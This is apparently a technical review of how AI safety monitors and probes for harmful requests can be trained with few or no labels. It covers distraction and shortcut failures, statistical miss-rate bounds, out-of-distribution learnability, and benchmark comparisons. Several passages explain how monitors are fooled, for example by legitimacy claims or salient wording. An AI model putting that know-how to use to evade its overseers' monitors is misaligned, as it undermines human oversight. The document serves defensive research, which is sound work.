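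Farquhar and colleagues then used a more realistic distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. Most label-free probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer, without representing her opinion.

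Alice's view also had an effect when the prompt did not state it for each case. In a test on topics, example answers showed that Alice disliked capitalism and always answered wrongly about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answers about companies while doing relatively well on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave correct answers. A model further trained to follow instructions was less affected, and the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a clear effect.

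For a safety monitor, a user's claim that a request is legitimate might play the same role as Alice's opinion. A statement like "My supervisor has approved this" can appear in both harmful and harmless requests. A monitor that had learned to detect such claims would look consistent and confident, but users could easily fool it.

### Three difficulties in realistic data

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Callum Canavan and colleagues, February 2026) tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had not been trained as chat assistants. The methods had to produce answers without written reasoning.

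| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | Compares the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false" |
| Bootstrapped prompting | Uses the model's earlier answers as examples in the prompt and repeats the process |
| CCS; first principal component | Train probes on contrast pairs without labels |
| Easy-to-hard training | Trains a probe on a much easier task with labels and applies it to the hard task |
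| CCS with an easy task | Adds the labelled loss on the easy task to the CCS loss on the hard one |
| Ensembles | Combine many random probes or many principal components |
| Labelled ceilings | Use correct labels for the hard task, either to train a probe or as examples in the prompt |

The labelled ceilings show how much of the information a method could have recovered with correct labels. Canavan and colleagues also used labels to choose the sign of each fully label-free probe, and they chose the layer by how well CCS performed on unmodified maths problems. Both choices are hidden supervision. An easy-to-hard probe gets its sign from the labels on its easy task, which was a set of statements that one number is larger than another.

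In one test, the methods had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. Adding a sentence that attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it was more salient to the model.

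Distractions already present in the data also misled the methods, so an operator who asks about one harm may get a detector for another. On a collection of political statements, the prompt was about factual accuracy, but every method except the ensembles of principal components gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On comments from a news site, the prompt was about sexually explicit content, but nearly all the methods tracked toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

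When every claim in the training set is incorrect, subtracting the means, as CCS does, should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in the last word. Yet on maths solutions, CCS and the first principal component did at least as well with only incorrect examples as with a balanced set, though they did significantly worse with only correct examples. The means alone evidently don't predict how well a probe will perform.

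The other test of balance is closer to the work of a safety monitor. Each example was a sequence of ten commands that an AI agent had given a computer. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran dummy malware. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only easy-to-hard training exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, even though the probe had learned only from comparisons of numbers. But it reached only 0.67 on the smaller model, where CCS achieved 0.75 with balanced data.

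Performance was already poor with balanced training data. In a summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to salient features such as answer length. A probe could also gain some accuracy just by recognising the style of a weaker model, which had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

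**Questions without a clear answer.** The last test mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions high, incorrect ones low and the political claims in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

where $G$ is the set of scores on maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. If both sets have the same average, with variances of 4 for maths and 1 for politics, the mixture has a variance of 2.5 and $R$ is 0.8. Equal confidence on both subjects gives 0.5. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct, while some of the other methods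 had learned to separate maths from politics. A monitor with this weakness would give confident verdicts on borderline requests that it should send to a person.

These experiments did not directly test methods that retrain the whole model, such as Internal Coherence Maximization with its final training step or Martin and Roger's self-labelling loop. Like prompting, both methods use the wording of a question to identify the property they want. The results on political statements and news comments suggest that wording alone may not be enough when another property is more salient.

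### How far the remedies help

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distractions before training the probe, using a method called cluster normalisation. It averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and subtracts the means within each group instead of over the whole dataset. In the example above, the "Banana" pairs would form their own group. The distracting number is +1 in every "positive" text there and −1 in every "negative" text, so subtracting the means makes it zero. Because the grouping uses the average of each pair, it should not separate pairs by which of their two answers is true.

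The figures below are accuracies at judging film reviews with Mistral 7B.

| Distraction | Probe | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

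Laurito and colleagues also found the problem milder than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral, Alice's opinion lowered the accuracy of CCS, but only a few probes learned to predict that opinion. They could not reproduce the experiment with Alice's dislike of capitalism on any of the three models they tried.

Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when they applied cluster normalisation to maths problems that included a professor's opinion. This may be because the professor named a different number for each problem, so the opinions did not form a few distinct groups. The method can remove only distractions that divide the pairs into groups a program can find.

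Better prompts can help too. Laurito and colleagues asked a model whether claims about common misconceptions were true, with and without an instruction to interpret each claim literally and avoid myths. The instruction raised the accuracy of the first principal component from 0.66 to 0.79 and that of CCS from 0.66 to 0.73. A probe trained with labels reached 0.81 with either prompt, so the activations contained the information in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues object that there is no principled way to choose the prompt. They could see which wording worked best only because they had the correct answers.

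The hope behind ensembles is that truth will be among the salient features, even if it isn't the most salient one. One version adds each new probe's vote to the total, reversing the vote's sign if the probe disagrees with the existing ensemble on more than half the examples. Another gives more weight to probes that do better on the easy labelled task. An ensemble of principal components avoided the political-leaning trap but failed on the news comments. Training a single probe with both the CCS loss and the easy labels also helped in some cases, but no combination worked reliably.

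Easy labelled tasks seem the most promising of these remedies, because they supply outside information about which feature is the right one. A method that uses them is no longer label-free, though the labels are easy to obtain. The result on the smaller Llama model shows that a direction learned on an easy task may not work on a hard one.

### Shortcuts in labelled monitors

A monitor trained with labels may not have learned harm either. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes trained on harmful and harmless prompts were at least 98% accurate on other prompts from the same datasets, but their detection rates on harmful prompts from two different datasets ranged from 0% to 43%.

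A badly placed threshold cannot explain the worst of these failures. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flagged about 10% of unfamiliar harmless prompts but none of the harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Its harmful training examples were questions and its harmless ones were mostly instructions, so it may have learned to distinguish questions from instructions.

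Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by testing a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar datasets, so high accuracy there does not require understanding harm. They also had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, such as by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions, but correctly classified most of them as harmless after GPT-4o rephrased them. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

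Lie detectors show similar problems. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception on data in which truth and a possible shortcut pointed in opposite directions:

- **Likelihood.** Examples in the prompt rewarded false answers, which made a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **A character's belief.** The model played a character who privately held a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
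- **Compliance.** The prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer broke this rule, "(13)", and the wrong answer followed it, "[11]".

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three after training on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions. The same researchers designed the new probe and the tests, so it still needs independent testing, but the result suggests that better training data can remove a known shortcut.

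Labels help here because they let training penalize a shortcut. Suppose alarming words appear in 90 of 100 harmful training prompts and in 10 of 100 harmless ones. A labelled probe that relies on these words misclassifies 20 prompts, and each mistake raises its loss. A CCS probe that relies on them can have a loss of zero, and adding more counterexamples would not change that. If the words appear in every harmful prompt and no harmless one, labelled training cannot distinguish the shortcut from harm either. Held-out labels can then reveal the shortcut, but only if the test includes harmful prompts without the words or harmless prompts with them. Test prompts from the same source would repeat the pattern, as the 98% accuracies show.

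### Checks a builder can run

Canavan and colleagues warn that a label-free method may fail without anyone noticing, because people are most likely to use it where they have no correct answers to test it against. Some checks don't need those answers. For example, a program can add a distraction to the data and record where it was added. Researchers can then measure whether the monitor's output follows the distraction without knowing which cases are harmful.

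| Check | Warning sign | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Add one of two random words, or one of two opinions, to each training case and retrain | The scores separate the cases by what was added | None |
| Retrain with different starting weights and reworded prompts | Many verdicts change | None |
| Ask about a different property, such as rudeness instead of danger | The verdicts stay nearly the same | None |
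| Make harmful requests harmless but keep their wording and structure | The monitor still raises the alarm | Some known harmful requests to edit |
| Compare the monitor with a random probe, a word-counting classifier and a labelled probe | It does little better than the random probe or the word counter | A labelled test set |
| Test cases where harm and a suspected shortcut point in opposite directions | The scores follow the shortcut | Labels for those cases |
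| Train on data with a realistic share of harmful cases | The detection rate drops | A labelled test set |
| Include requests that reasonable reviewers would disagree about | The scores are as extreme as on clear cases | Reviewers' judgements |

Checks that need no labels can reveal a bad monitor, but passing them does not confirm that a monitor detects harm. A monitor that is unaffected by "Banana" and gives the same verdicts after every retraining may still have learned to detect chemistry. To rule that out, the builder needs to test it on labelled examples of harmless chemistry questions and harmful requests about other subjects. The builder should also fix the layer, the prompt and the sign of the score before looking at the test labels, or choose them using a separate labelled set.

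## Which guarantees are lost without labels?

Labelled test cases also let a builder estimate how often a monitor misses harm. Suppose a finished monitor flags every one of 300 independent harmful cases. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance is about 5% when $p$ is 1%, so the builder can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

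With $n$ cases and no misses, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 cases. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and the medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of operations. A single miss among the 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

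The cases have to be independent and of the same kind as the harmful cases that will come up in use. If the 300 are paraphrases of ten requests, the builder has closer to ten cases, for which the bound is 26%.

The bound holds however the builder trained the monitor, so it also applies to a one-class detector that passes the same test. Without any labelled harmful cases, no such bound exists. A trusted set supports a similar bound on false alarms, which conformal thresholds use, but not on misses, because it contains no harmful cases.

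### Two worlds with the same safe data

Suppose a monitor reads a single number from a model's activations. In safe cases, this number follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor raises an alarm above 1.96 or below −1.96, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

If people who want harmful help write strange prompts, and the numbers for those prompts follow a bell curve around 4 with the same spread, the monitor misses about 2% of them. If they write plainly instead, and the numbers cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the monitor misses more than 99.9%.

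An operator with only safe data sees the same data in both worlds, trains the same monitor and measures the same false-alarm rate. More safe data would not help, because the two worlds differ only in where the harmful cases lie. Any bound on the miss rate that holds in both worlds has to be close to 100%, which is too high to be useful.

The second world is an exaggeration, but the monitor of Min and colleagues also missed most plain harmful requests on Llama-3.

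### Ranking cases by a ratio of densities

Let $p_0(x)$ be the density of safe cases at a point $x$, meaning how common they are there, and $p_1(x)$ the density of harmful cases. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test at any given false-alarm rate ranks cases by

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

and flags those with the highest ratios. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects more harm.

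The invented example below sorts requests into four kinds and assumes that a monitor can recognise only the kind.

| Kind of request | Share of safe cases, $p_0$ | Share of harmful cases, $p_1$ | $p_1/p_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Household chemicals | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 |
| Rare languages | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Scrambled text | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.25 |

If the operator tolerates a false-alarm rate of 10%, the best monitor flags every request about household chemicals and detects 80% of harmful cases. A one-class detector is fitted only to $p_0$, the distribution of safe cases, so it flags the inputs that are rarest among them, which here are scrambled text and rare languages. At the same false-alarm rate, it detects 12% of harmful cases.

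With labelled examples of safe and harmful cases, the task becomes ordinary classification, as *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) points out, and an operator can come close to the best rule without knowing the densities. A one-class detector needs an assumption about $p_1$ instead. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) shows that flagging the cases with the lowest $p_0$ is optimal if harmful cases are spread evenly over the whole region where safe cases occur. It also notes that most work on one-class detection makes this assumption without stating it, and that detectors can do arbitrarily badly when it is false.

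"Evenly" also depends on how the data is represented. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere and no value is anomalous. The square of that number has a much lower density near 1 than near 0, so a density-based detector applied to the square will rate values near 1 as the most anomalous. A one-class detector can therefore flag different inputs when it is applied to another layer or a rescaled activation, even if the new numbers contain the same information. Squaring changes $p_0$ and $p_1$ by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same.

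### What unlabelled traffic restores

Operators usually have traffic as well as a trusted set. If a share $\pi$ of the traffic is harmful, its density is $p_X(x) = (1-\pi)\,p_0(x) + \pi\,p_1(x)$. Dividing by $p_0$ gives

$$\frac{p_X(x)}{p_0(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The right-hand side increases with $p_1/p_0$ as long as $\pi$ is above zero. Ranking cases by how much more common they are in traffic than in the trusted set therefore gives the same order as the best test, and the operator doesn't need to know $\pi$. Scott and Blanchard (2009) published an early version of this result in *Novelty detection*, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott developed it in full.

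| Kind of request | $p_1/p_0$ | $p_X/p_0$ if 10% of traffic is harmful | $p_X/p_0$ if 0.1% is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 8 | 1.70 | 1.0070 |
| Scrambled text | 2.25 | 1.125 | 1.0013 |
| Rare languages | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| Everyday questions | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.9991 |

The operator trains a classifier to tell trusted cases from traffic, then sets the alarm threshold using trusted cases it wasn't trained on. A one-class detector scores a single harmful request about chemicals as ordinary. But a large number of them makes requests of that kind more common in traffic than in the trusted set, and the classifier can learn this difference.

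As the last column shows, the ratios are all close to 1 when harm is rare, so the operator needs a great deal of data to tell them apart. Suppose the operator compares the share of chemical requests in equally large samples of trusted cases and traffic. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each sample needs about 190 cases if 10% of traffic is harmful, 15,000 at 1% and 1.5 million at 0.1%.

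Blanchard and colleagues prove a general bound with the same dependence on $\pi$. For a classifier $\hat f$ chosen from a class of limited complexity,

$$R_1(\hat f) - R_1(f^*) \le \frac{c}{\pi}\,(\varepsilon_m + \varepsilon_n)$$

where $R_1$ is the miss rate, $f^*$ is the best classifier in the class at the chosen false-alarm rate, and $c$ is a constant. The terms $\varepsilon_m$ and $\varepsilon_n$ shrink roughly with the square root of the number of trusted cases $m$ and traffic cases $n$. Dividing by $\pi$ magnifies small errors. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, an error of 0.05 percentage points in telling traffic from trusted cases could cost up to 50 points in the miss rate.

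Their experiments show the effect. They took 18 standard two-class datasets, treated one class in each as normal and the other as novel, and compared a one-class detector with a detector that also used unlabelled data. They set up both detectors without looking at the test labels. The table gives AUROCs for five of the datasets, with different shares of novel cases in the unlabelled data.

| Dataset | One-class | 50% novel | 20% novel | 10% novel | None novel |
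|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice | 0.415 | 0.935 | 0.702 | 0.630 | 0.523 |
| Ionosphere | 0.256 | 0.926 | 0.695 | 0.618 | 0.520 |
| Waveform | 0.761 | 0.958 | 0.839 | 0.801 | 0.487 |
| Heart | 0.793 | 0.854 | 0.690 | 0.593 | 0.506 |
| Thyroid | 0.985 | 0.966 | 0.889 | 0.786 | 0.590 |

On Ionosphere, the one-class detector did far worse than guessing, because the novel cases tended to lie where normal cases were most common. Adding unlabelled data corrected this completely when half of the cases were novel. Across all 18 datasets, the detector with unlabelled data did better on 14 when 50% of cases were novel, but on only 7 when 10% were. The samples were small, though, and at 10% some contained fewer than ten novel cases. A company with millions of conversations would have much more data, but its share of harmful cases would probably be far below 10%.

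When the traffic contains no harm at all, the classifier has to separate two identical distributions and can only guess. Blanchard and colleagues tried adding artificial points, spread evenly over the space, to the unlabelled data. If there are no real novelties, the classifier learns to separate normal cases from the artificial ones, which makes it a one-class detector. If there are many, they outweigh the artificial points. These hybrids had the best average rank when 10% or 20% of the unlabelled cases were novel. On the Heart dataset with 10% novelties, adding as many artificial points as there were unlabelled cases raised the AUROC from 0.593 to 0.778, close to the one-class result. On the Splice dataset, it lowered the AUROC from 0.630 to 0.518.

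**Anything new counts as harm.** In this method, $p_1$ stands for whatever is in the traffic but not in the trusted set. If an operator collects the trusted set in spring and the traffic in December, requests for Christmas recipes may have the highest ratio. Collecting both in the same month would help, but the trusted set would still come from a particular group, perhaps employees or long-standing customers, who will ask about different things from the general public. The harmless text that Chen and colleagues added to their tests would probably cause false alarms here as well.

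Having some harmful examples in the trusted set does less damage. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the set is harmful, the ranking stays correct as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\pi$, the harmful share of the traffic, although the differences between the ratios shrink. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\pi$, the ranking reverses.

### A ranking without a miss rate

Even a perfect ranking doesn't tell the operator how much harm gets through. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of fresh trusted cases and 8% of traffic. The extra alarms show that the traffic contains something new, and Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on its share:

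$$\pi \ge 1 - \frac{\text{share of traffic not flagged}}{\text{share of trusted cases not flagged}} = 1 - \frac{0.92}{0.95} \approx 3.2\%$$

The same alarm counts fit very different miss rates:

| Harmful share of traffic | Share of harmful cases that the monitor misses |
|---|---|
| 3.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 35% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 20% | 80% |

An upper bound on $\pi$ would rule out the lower rows, but Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound holds for every possible distribution, except in special cases such as data with only finitely many possible values. This is because harmful cases can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from safe ones. An operator can therefore use unlabelled traffic to establish that it contains unfamiliar cases, but not to rule them out.

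### When safe examples are enough

Machine-learning researchers call cases that come from a different source than the training data "out of distribution". Several have asked when a method can learn to detect such cases from normal data alone. They call the problem learnable if some method, given enough normal examples, gets as close as desired to the best available detector in every world on a given list. If the problem is not learnable, no method can do this for the whole list, though a particular detector may still work well in a particular world.

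In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues prove that the problem is not learnable if the list contains every possible world, because safe and harmful cases overlap in some worlds. The chemical requests in the example above show why. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 1,000 cases include about 99 safe requests about chemicals and 8 harmful ones, so not flagging them causes fewer errors. If half of the traffic is harmful, there are 50 safe ones and 400 harmful ones, so flagging them causes fewer errors. The safe examples are the same in both worlds, so they cannot be used to choose between the two rules.

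AUROC doesn't depend on the share of cases that are harmful, but Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for it. The best ranking depends on which harmful cases occur, and the safe examples don't determine that either.

Fang and colleagues show that the problem remains unlearnable for detectors of limited complexity even if safe and harmful cases never overlap. In this setting, ordinary fully connected neural networks can learn it only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Activations technically meet this condition, since numbers in a computer take finitely many values. But this helps little in practice, because a monitor that accepted only activations it had already seen would need examples of practically every safe one.

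Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, extend this result to detectors of any complexity. Any finite set of safe examples is consistent with infinitely many distributions of safe and harmful cases, and a monitor that guards against all of them has to flag many safe cases. If 10% of cases are harmful, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below 9% for every distribution in which safe and harmful cases don't overlap. That limit is only one percentage point below the 10% error rate of a monitor that never raises an alarm.

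They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that safe data alone would be enough whenever a perfect detector belongs to a class simple enough to learn from labels. Their counterexample uses rules that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one forbidden point. A learner could find that point from one labelled harmful example, but with only safe examples it can only rule out other points one at a time.

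The positive results need more specific knowledge. Suppose the operator knows that every harmful case lies more than a distance $\tau$ from every safe one. The monitor can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a trusted example and flag the rest. With trusted examples at 1.0, 1.4 and 3.0 and $\tau = 0.5$, it accepts the numbers from 0.5 to 1.9 and from 2.5 to 3.5. It misses no harmful cases, and its false-alarm rate falls as additional trusted examples cover more of the safe cases.

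Garov and Chaudhuri give conditions of this kind for several situations. The last column shows whether the operator can know in advance how many trusted examples are enough.

| What the operator knows | A rule that works | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and harmful regions do not overlap | None in general | – |
| They lie more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Accept cases within $\tau$ of a trusted example | Only with a limit on the size of the safe region |
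| They do not overlap, and the density of safe or of harmful cases changes no faster than a known rate | Accept cases very near trusted examples, or where trusted examples are dense enough | Only with the same limit |
| They do not overlap, and the safe region has no dents or holes | None in general, in two or more dimensions | – |
| The same, and safe cases have a density | Accept cases that lie between trusted examples | No |

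A monitor's builder would struggle to verify any of these conditions. Measuring $\tau$ requires harmful examples, and $\tau$ could be tiny, since two questions about cleaning products that differ only in intent may have very similar activations. No trusted set could cover the full space either, because cutting each of 4,096 dimensions in half produces $2^{4096}$ boxes, and each would need an example. The rule can work only if safe activations occupy a much smaller region than the full space. They probably do, but nobody has shown that the region is small enough.

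Fang and colleagues also give a necessary and sufficient condition for when the list contains finitely many safe distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each safe distribution, a single detector has to be nearly as good as possible on the safe cases and on every harmful distribution that might come with them. This is plausible for photographs that differ clearly in subject and style, but less plausible for harmful requests written in the same style as ordinary traffic. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

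### Estimating errors from agreement

An operator with no labels can sometimes estimate a monitor's error rate by comparing it with others. Take three monitors whose mistakes are independent, and assume that each is equally accurate on safe and harmful cases. If monitor $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, let $b_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. Two monitors $i$ and $j$ agree with probability $(1 + b_i b_j)/2$. The operator can observe how often each pair agrees and work out the products, written $c_{ij} = b_i b_j$. Then

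$$b_1 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

For example, if the pairs agree in 74%, 66% and 62% of cases, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives $b_1 = 0.8$, so the first monitor is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

Two monitors would not be enough to determine each one's accuracy. If they agree in 74% of cases, their accuracies could be 90% and 80%, but they could also be 98% and 75%.

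Agreement rates leave the sign ambiguous, because three monitors that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as three that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. An operator has to know from some other source that the monitors are right more often than wrong. Contrast-Consistent Search has the same ambiguity, and the zero-loss proof shows that even the correct sign would not be enough there.

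Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, prove a much more general result. Their method splits each input into three parts (views) that must be independent once the true class is known. It also uses statistics on all three views together, so it doesn't need equal accuracy on the two classes, and it can estimate both the error rate and measures such as cross-entropy. The data can differ greatly from the training data. But the views must carry enough information about the class, and the method needs more unlabelled cases as the rarest class becomes rarer.

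Their experiment used handwritten digits. They built each image from three random pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each, and then darkened parts of the test images to make them differ from the training images. The method estimated the error rate accurately from 10,000 unlabelled test images. But this construction guarantees independent views, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would do on data that wasn't built this way.

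The assumption that monitors err independently is the weak point for safety monitors. If three monitors make the same mistakes on 10% of cases and are right on the rest, they always agree, so the formula above gives each an accuracy of 100% instead of 90%. The closely correlated scores of Johnston and colleagues' detectors suggest that monitors reading the same model's activations will probably share many errors. Three monitors that separately read the user's message, the model's answer and the account's history might make more independent errors, but a single topic could still mislead all three.

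Steinhardt and Liang offer a partial remedy that allows the views to share mistakes that come from recognisable subtypes, such as different kinds of harm. The views must be independent within each subtype and carry enough information to tell the subtypes apart. Steinhardt and Liang leave open how to estimate errors when some dependence remains.

### Limits that labels do not remove

The bound from 300 labelled cases applies only to harms like those in the test. If a new kind of harm later makes up 5% of harmful cases and the monitor misses all of it, the overall miss rate could be about 6%, even though the test put it below 1%. Steinhardt and Liang call the usual assurance in machine learning "weak" because it holds only if the training and test data are similar.

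Wrong labels weaken the bound too. Suppose reviewers fail to recognise a fifth of the harmful cases, such as drug requests disguised as recipes, and mark them safe, so these cases never enter the harmful test set. A monitor trained on the same reviewers' labels may miss all of them and still pass the test, with a true miss rate of about 20%. Any rate measured on a fixed test can also become outdated if attackers adapt their prompts to the monitor.

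Some harmful requests are indistinguishable from safe ones in the monitor's input. A person planning a poisoning may ask the same question about a medicine's safe dose as a worried parent. If harmful and safe cases have identical distributions in the monitor's features, $p_1/p_0$ is 1 everywhere, and no monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% can detect more than 5% of the harm. More labels would not improve the monitor, but a labelled test would show that it was failing if reviewers had another way to learn what the person intended.

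| Guarantee | Signal required | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence | $n$ labelled harmful cases, none missed | Independent cases; correct labels; the same kinds of harm in use |
| Limit on the false-alarm rate | Fresh trusted cases | Safe traffic resembles the trusted set |
| Ranking close to the best possible | Many labelled cases of both kinds | The same kinds of cases in use |
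| The best ranking from safe data alone | Trusted set | Harm spreads evenly over the region of safe cases |
| Ranking close to the best possible, without labels | Trusted set and a large sample of traffic | Some traffic is harmful, and only harm makes it differ from the trusted set |
| Lower bound on the share of unfamiliar cases | Trusted set and traffic | Familiar traffic follows the same distribution as the trusted set |
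| No misses, with fewer false alarms as data grow | Trusted set | Harm lies more than a known distance from every safe case |
| Estimate of the error rate | Traffic with three views of each case | Views independent given the true class; someone knows which class is harmful |

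## How large is the gap in accuracy, and how many labels close it?

The limits that Garov and Chaudhuri proved concern the worst case, so a label-free monitor may do much better on the harms that researchers actually test. Min and colleagues found AUROC gaps of 0.03 to 0.16 between their monitor and a labelled detector. A broader study from September 2026, by Chen and colleagues at ETH Zürich, compares seven label-free detectors with a labelled linear probe on six models.

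For each model, the trusted set held about 206,000 examples, including maths problems, programming tasks and general-knowledge questions. The test used about 314,000 harmful cases of three kinds: requests for harmful content, hateful language, and jailbreaks generated by eight attack algorithms. The reported figures are averages across the three kinds. All the detectors used the activations at the last token of the model's own response, so they could classify a response only once it was complete.

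### Distance within a cluster

The main detector uses 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder. A typical text activates only a small fraction of them, about 100 on some models. Chen and colleagues observed that similar safe texts activate mostly the same features, a property they call local sparsity. In a typical cluster of similar texts on Llama 3 8B, 22 directions account for 90% of the variation in the most active features. A detector that works within clusters therefore has far less to estimate than one would expect from 16,384 features.

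The detector works as follows:

1. A program trains the autoencoder on the trusted activations and converts each one into a list of features $z$.
2. It sorts the trusted examples into 50 to 200 clusters and averages the features in each cluster $c$ to get a centre $\mu_c$.
3. It keeps the features that are active most often across the trusted set, between 25 and 400 depending on the model, and ignores the rest. The set of kept features, $M$, is called the mask.
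4. For a new case, it finds the nearest centre and adds up the differences over the kept features:

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} \big| z_j(x) - \mu_{c,j} \big|$$

With three kept features, a centre at (2, 0, 1) and a new case at (5, 0, 1.5), the anomaly score is 3 + 0 + 0.5 = 3.5.

A second detector learns a separate mask for each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as its score. On four of the models, it also slightly adjusts the autoencoder for each cluster.

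Harmful texts rarely activated features that safe ones did not. Within a cluster, the median overlap between the typical features of safe and harmful cases was at least 94%. The detector mostly picks up differences in how strongly the same features are active.

### The gap at a fixed false-alarm rate

The table compares the labelled probe with the best label-free result on each model. Detection rates are for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

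| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best label-free | Detection, probe | Detection, best label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96.4% | 69.4% (one-class support vector machine) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 90.5% | 45.7% (cluster distance) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.942 | 95.7% | 63.9% (Gaussian mixture) |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.925 | 94.8% | 72.5% (Gaussian mixture) |
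| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.904 | 94.2% | 64.2% (reconstruction by cluster) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.794 | 87.6% | 35.9% (reconstruction by cluster) |

Chen and colleagues found that an AUROC gap of roughly 0.04 to 0.08 on the five larger models corresponded to a large difference in detection rates. The probe detected 91% to 96% of harm on those models, while the best label-free detectors caught 46% to 73% and so missed between five and nine times as much.

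The detection rates matter more in use than AUROC because an operator has to pick one threshold. AUROC also counts performance at thresholds that would flag half of all safe traffic, which no operator would accept. If a million requests to Llama 3 8B included 1,000 harmful ones, each monitor would flag about 50,000 safe requests at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the probe would miss 95 harmful ones and the label-free detector would miss 543. Even 5% is a generous allowance, since Anthropic's finished system flagged 0.05% of queries in its trial.

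Comparing detectors by AUROC can also be misleading. On Ministral, the one-class support vector machine had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.914 for the cluster-distance detector, yet it caught slightly more harm at the 5% threshold.

The last column somewhat overstates how well an operator without labels could do, because the best method differs between models and the operator couldn't tell which to use. Across the five larger models, detection rates would range from 45% to 72% using only the reconstruction method and from 26% to 68% using only the cluster-distance method.

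Deep SVDD, which trains a network to move safe examples close to a fixed centre, did very badly. Its AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.54 on five of the models and 0.67 on Gemma. On three of the larger models, it flagged a smaller share of harmful cases than of safe ones. Results also varied widely between training runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that Deep SVDD fails to learn a useful representation here. This fits its training objective, which does nothing to preserve information about harm.

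### Where labels entered the label-free results

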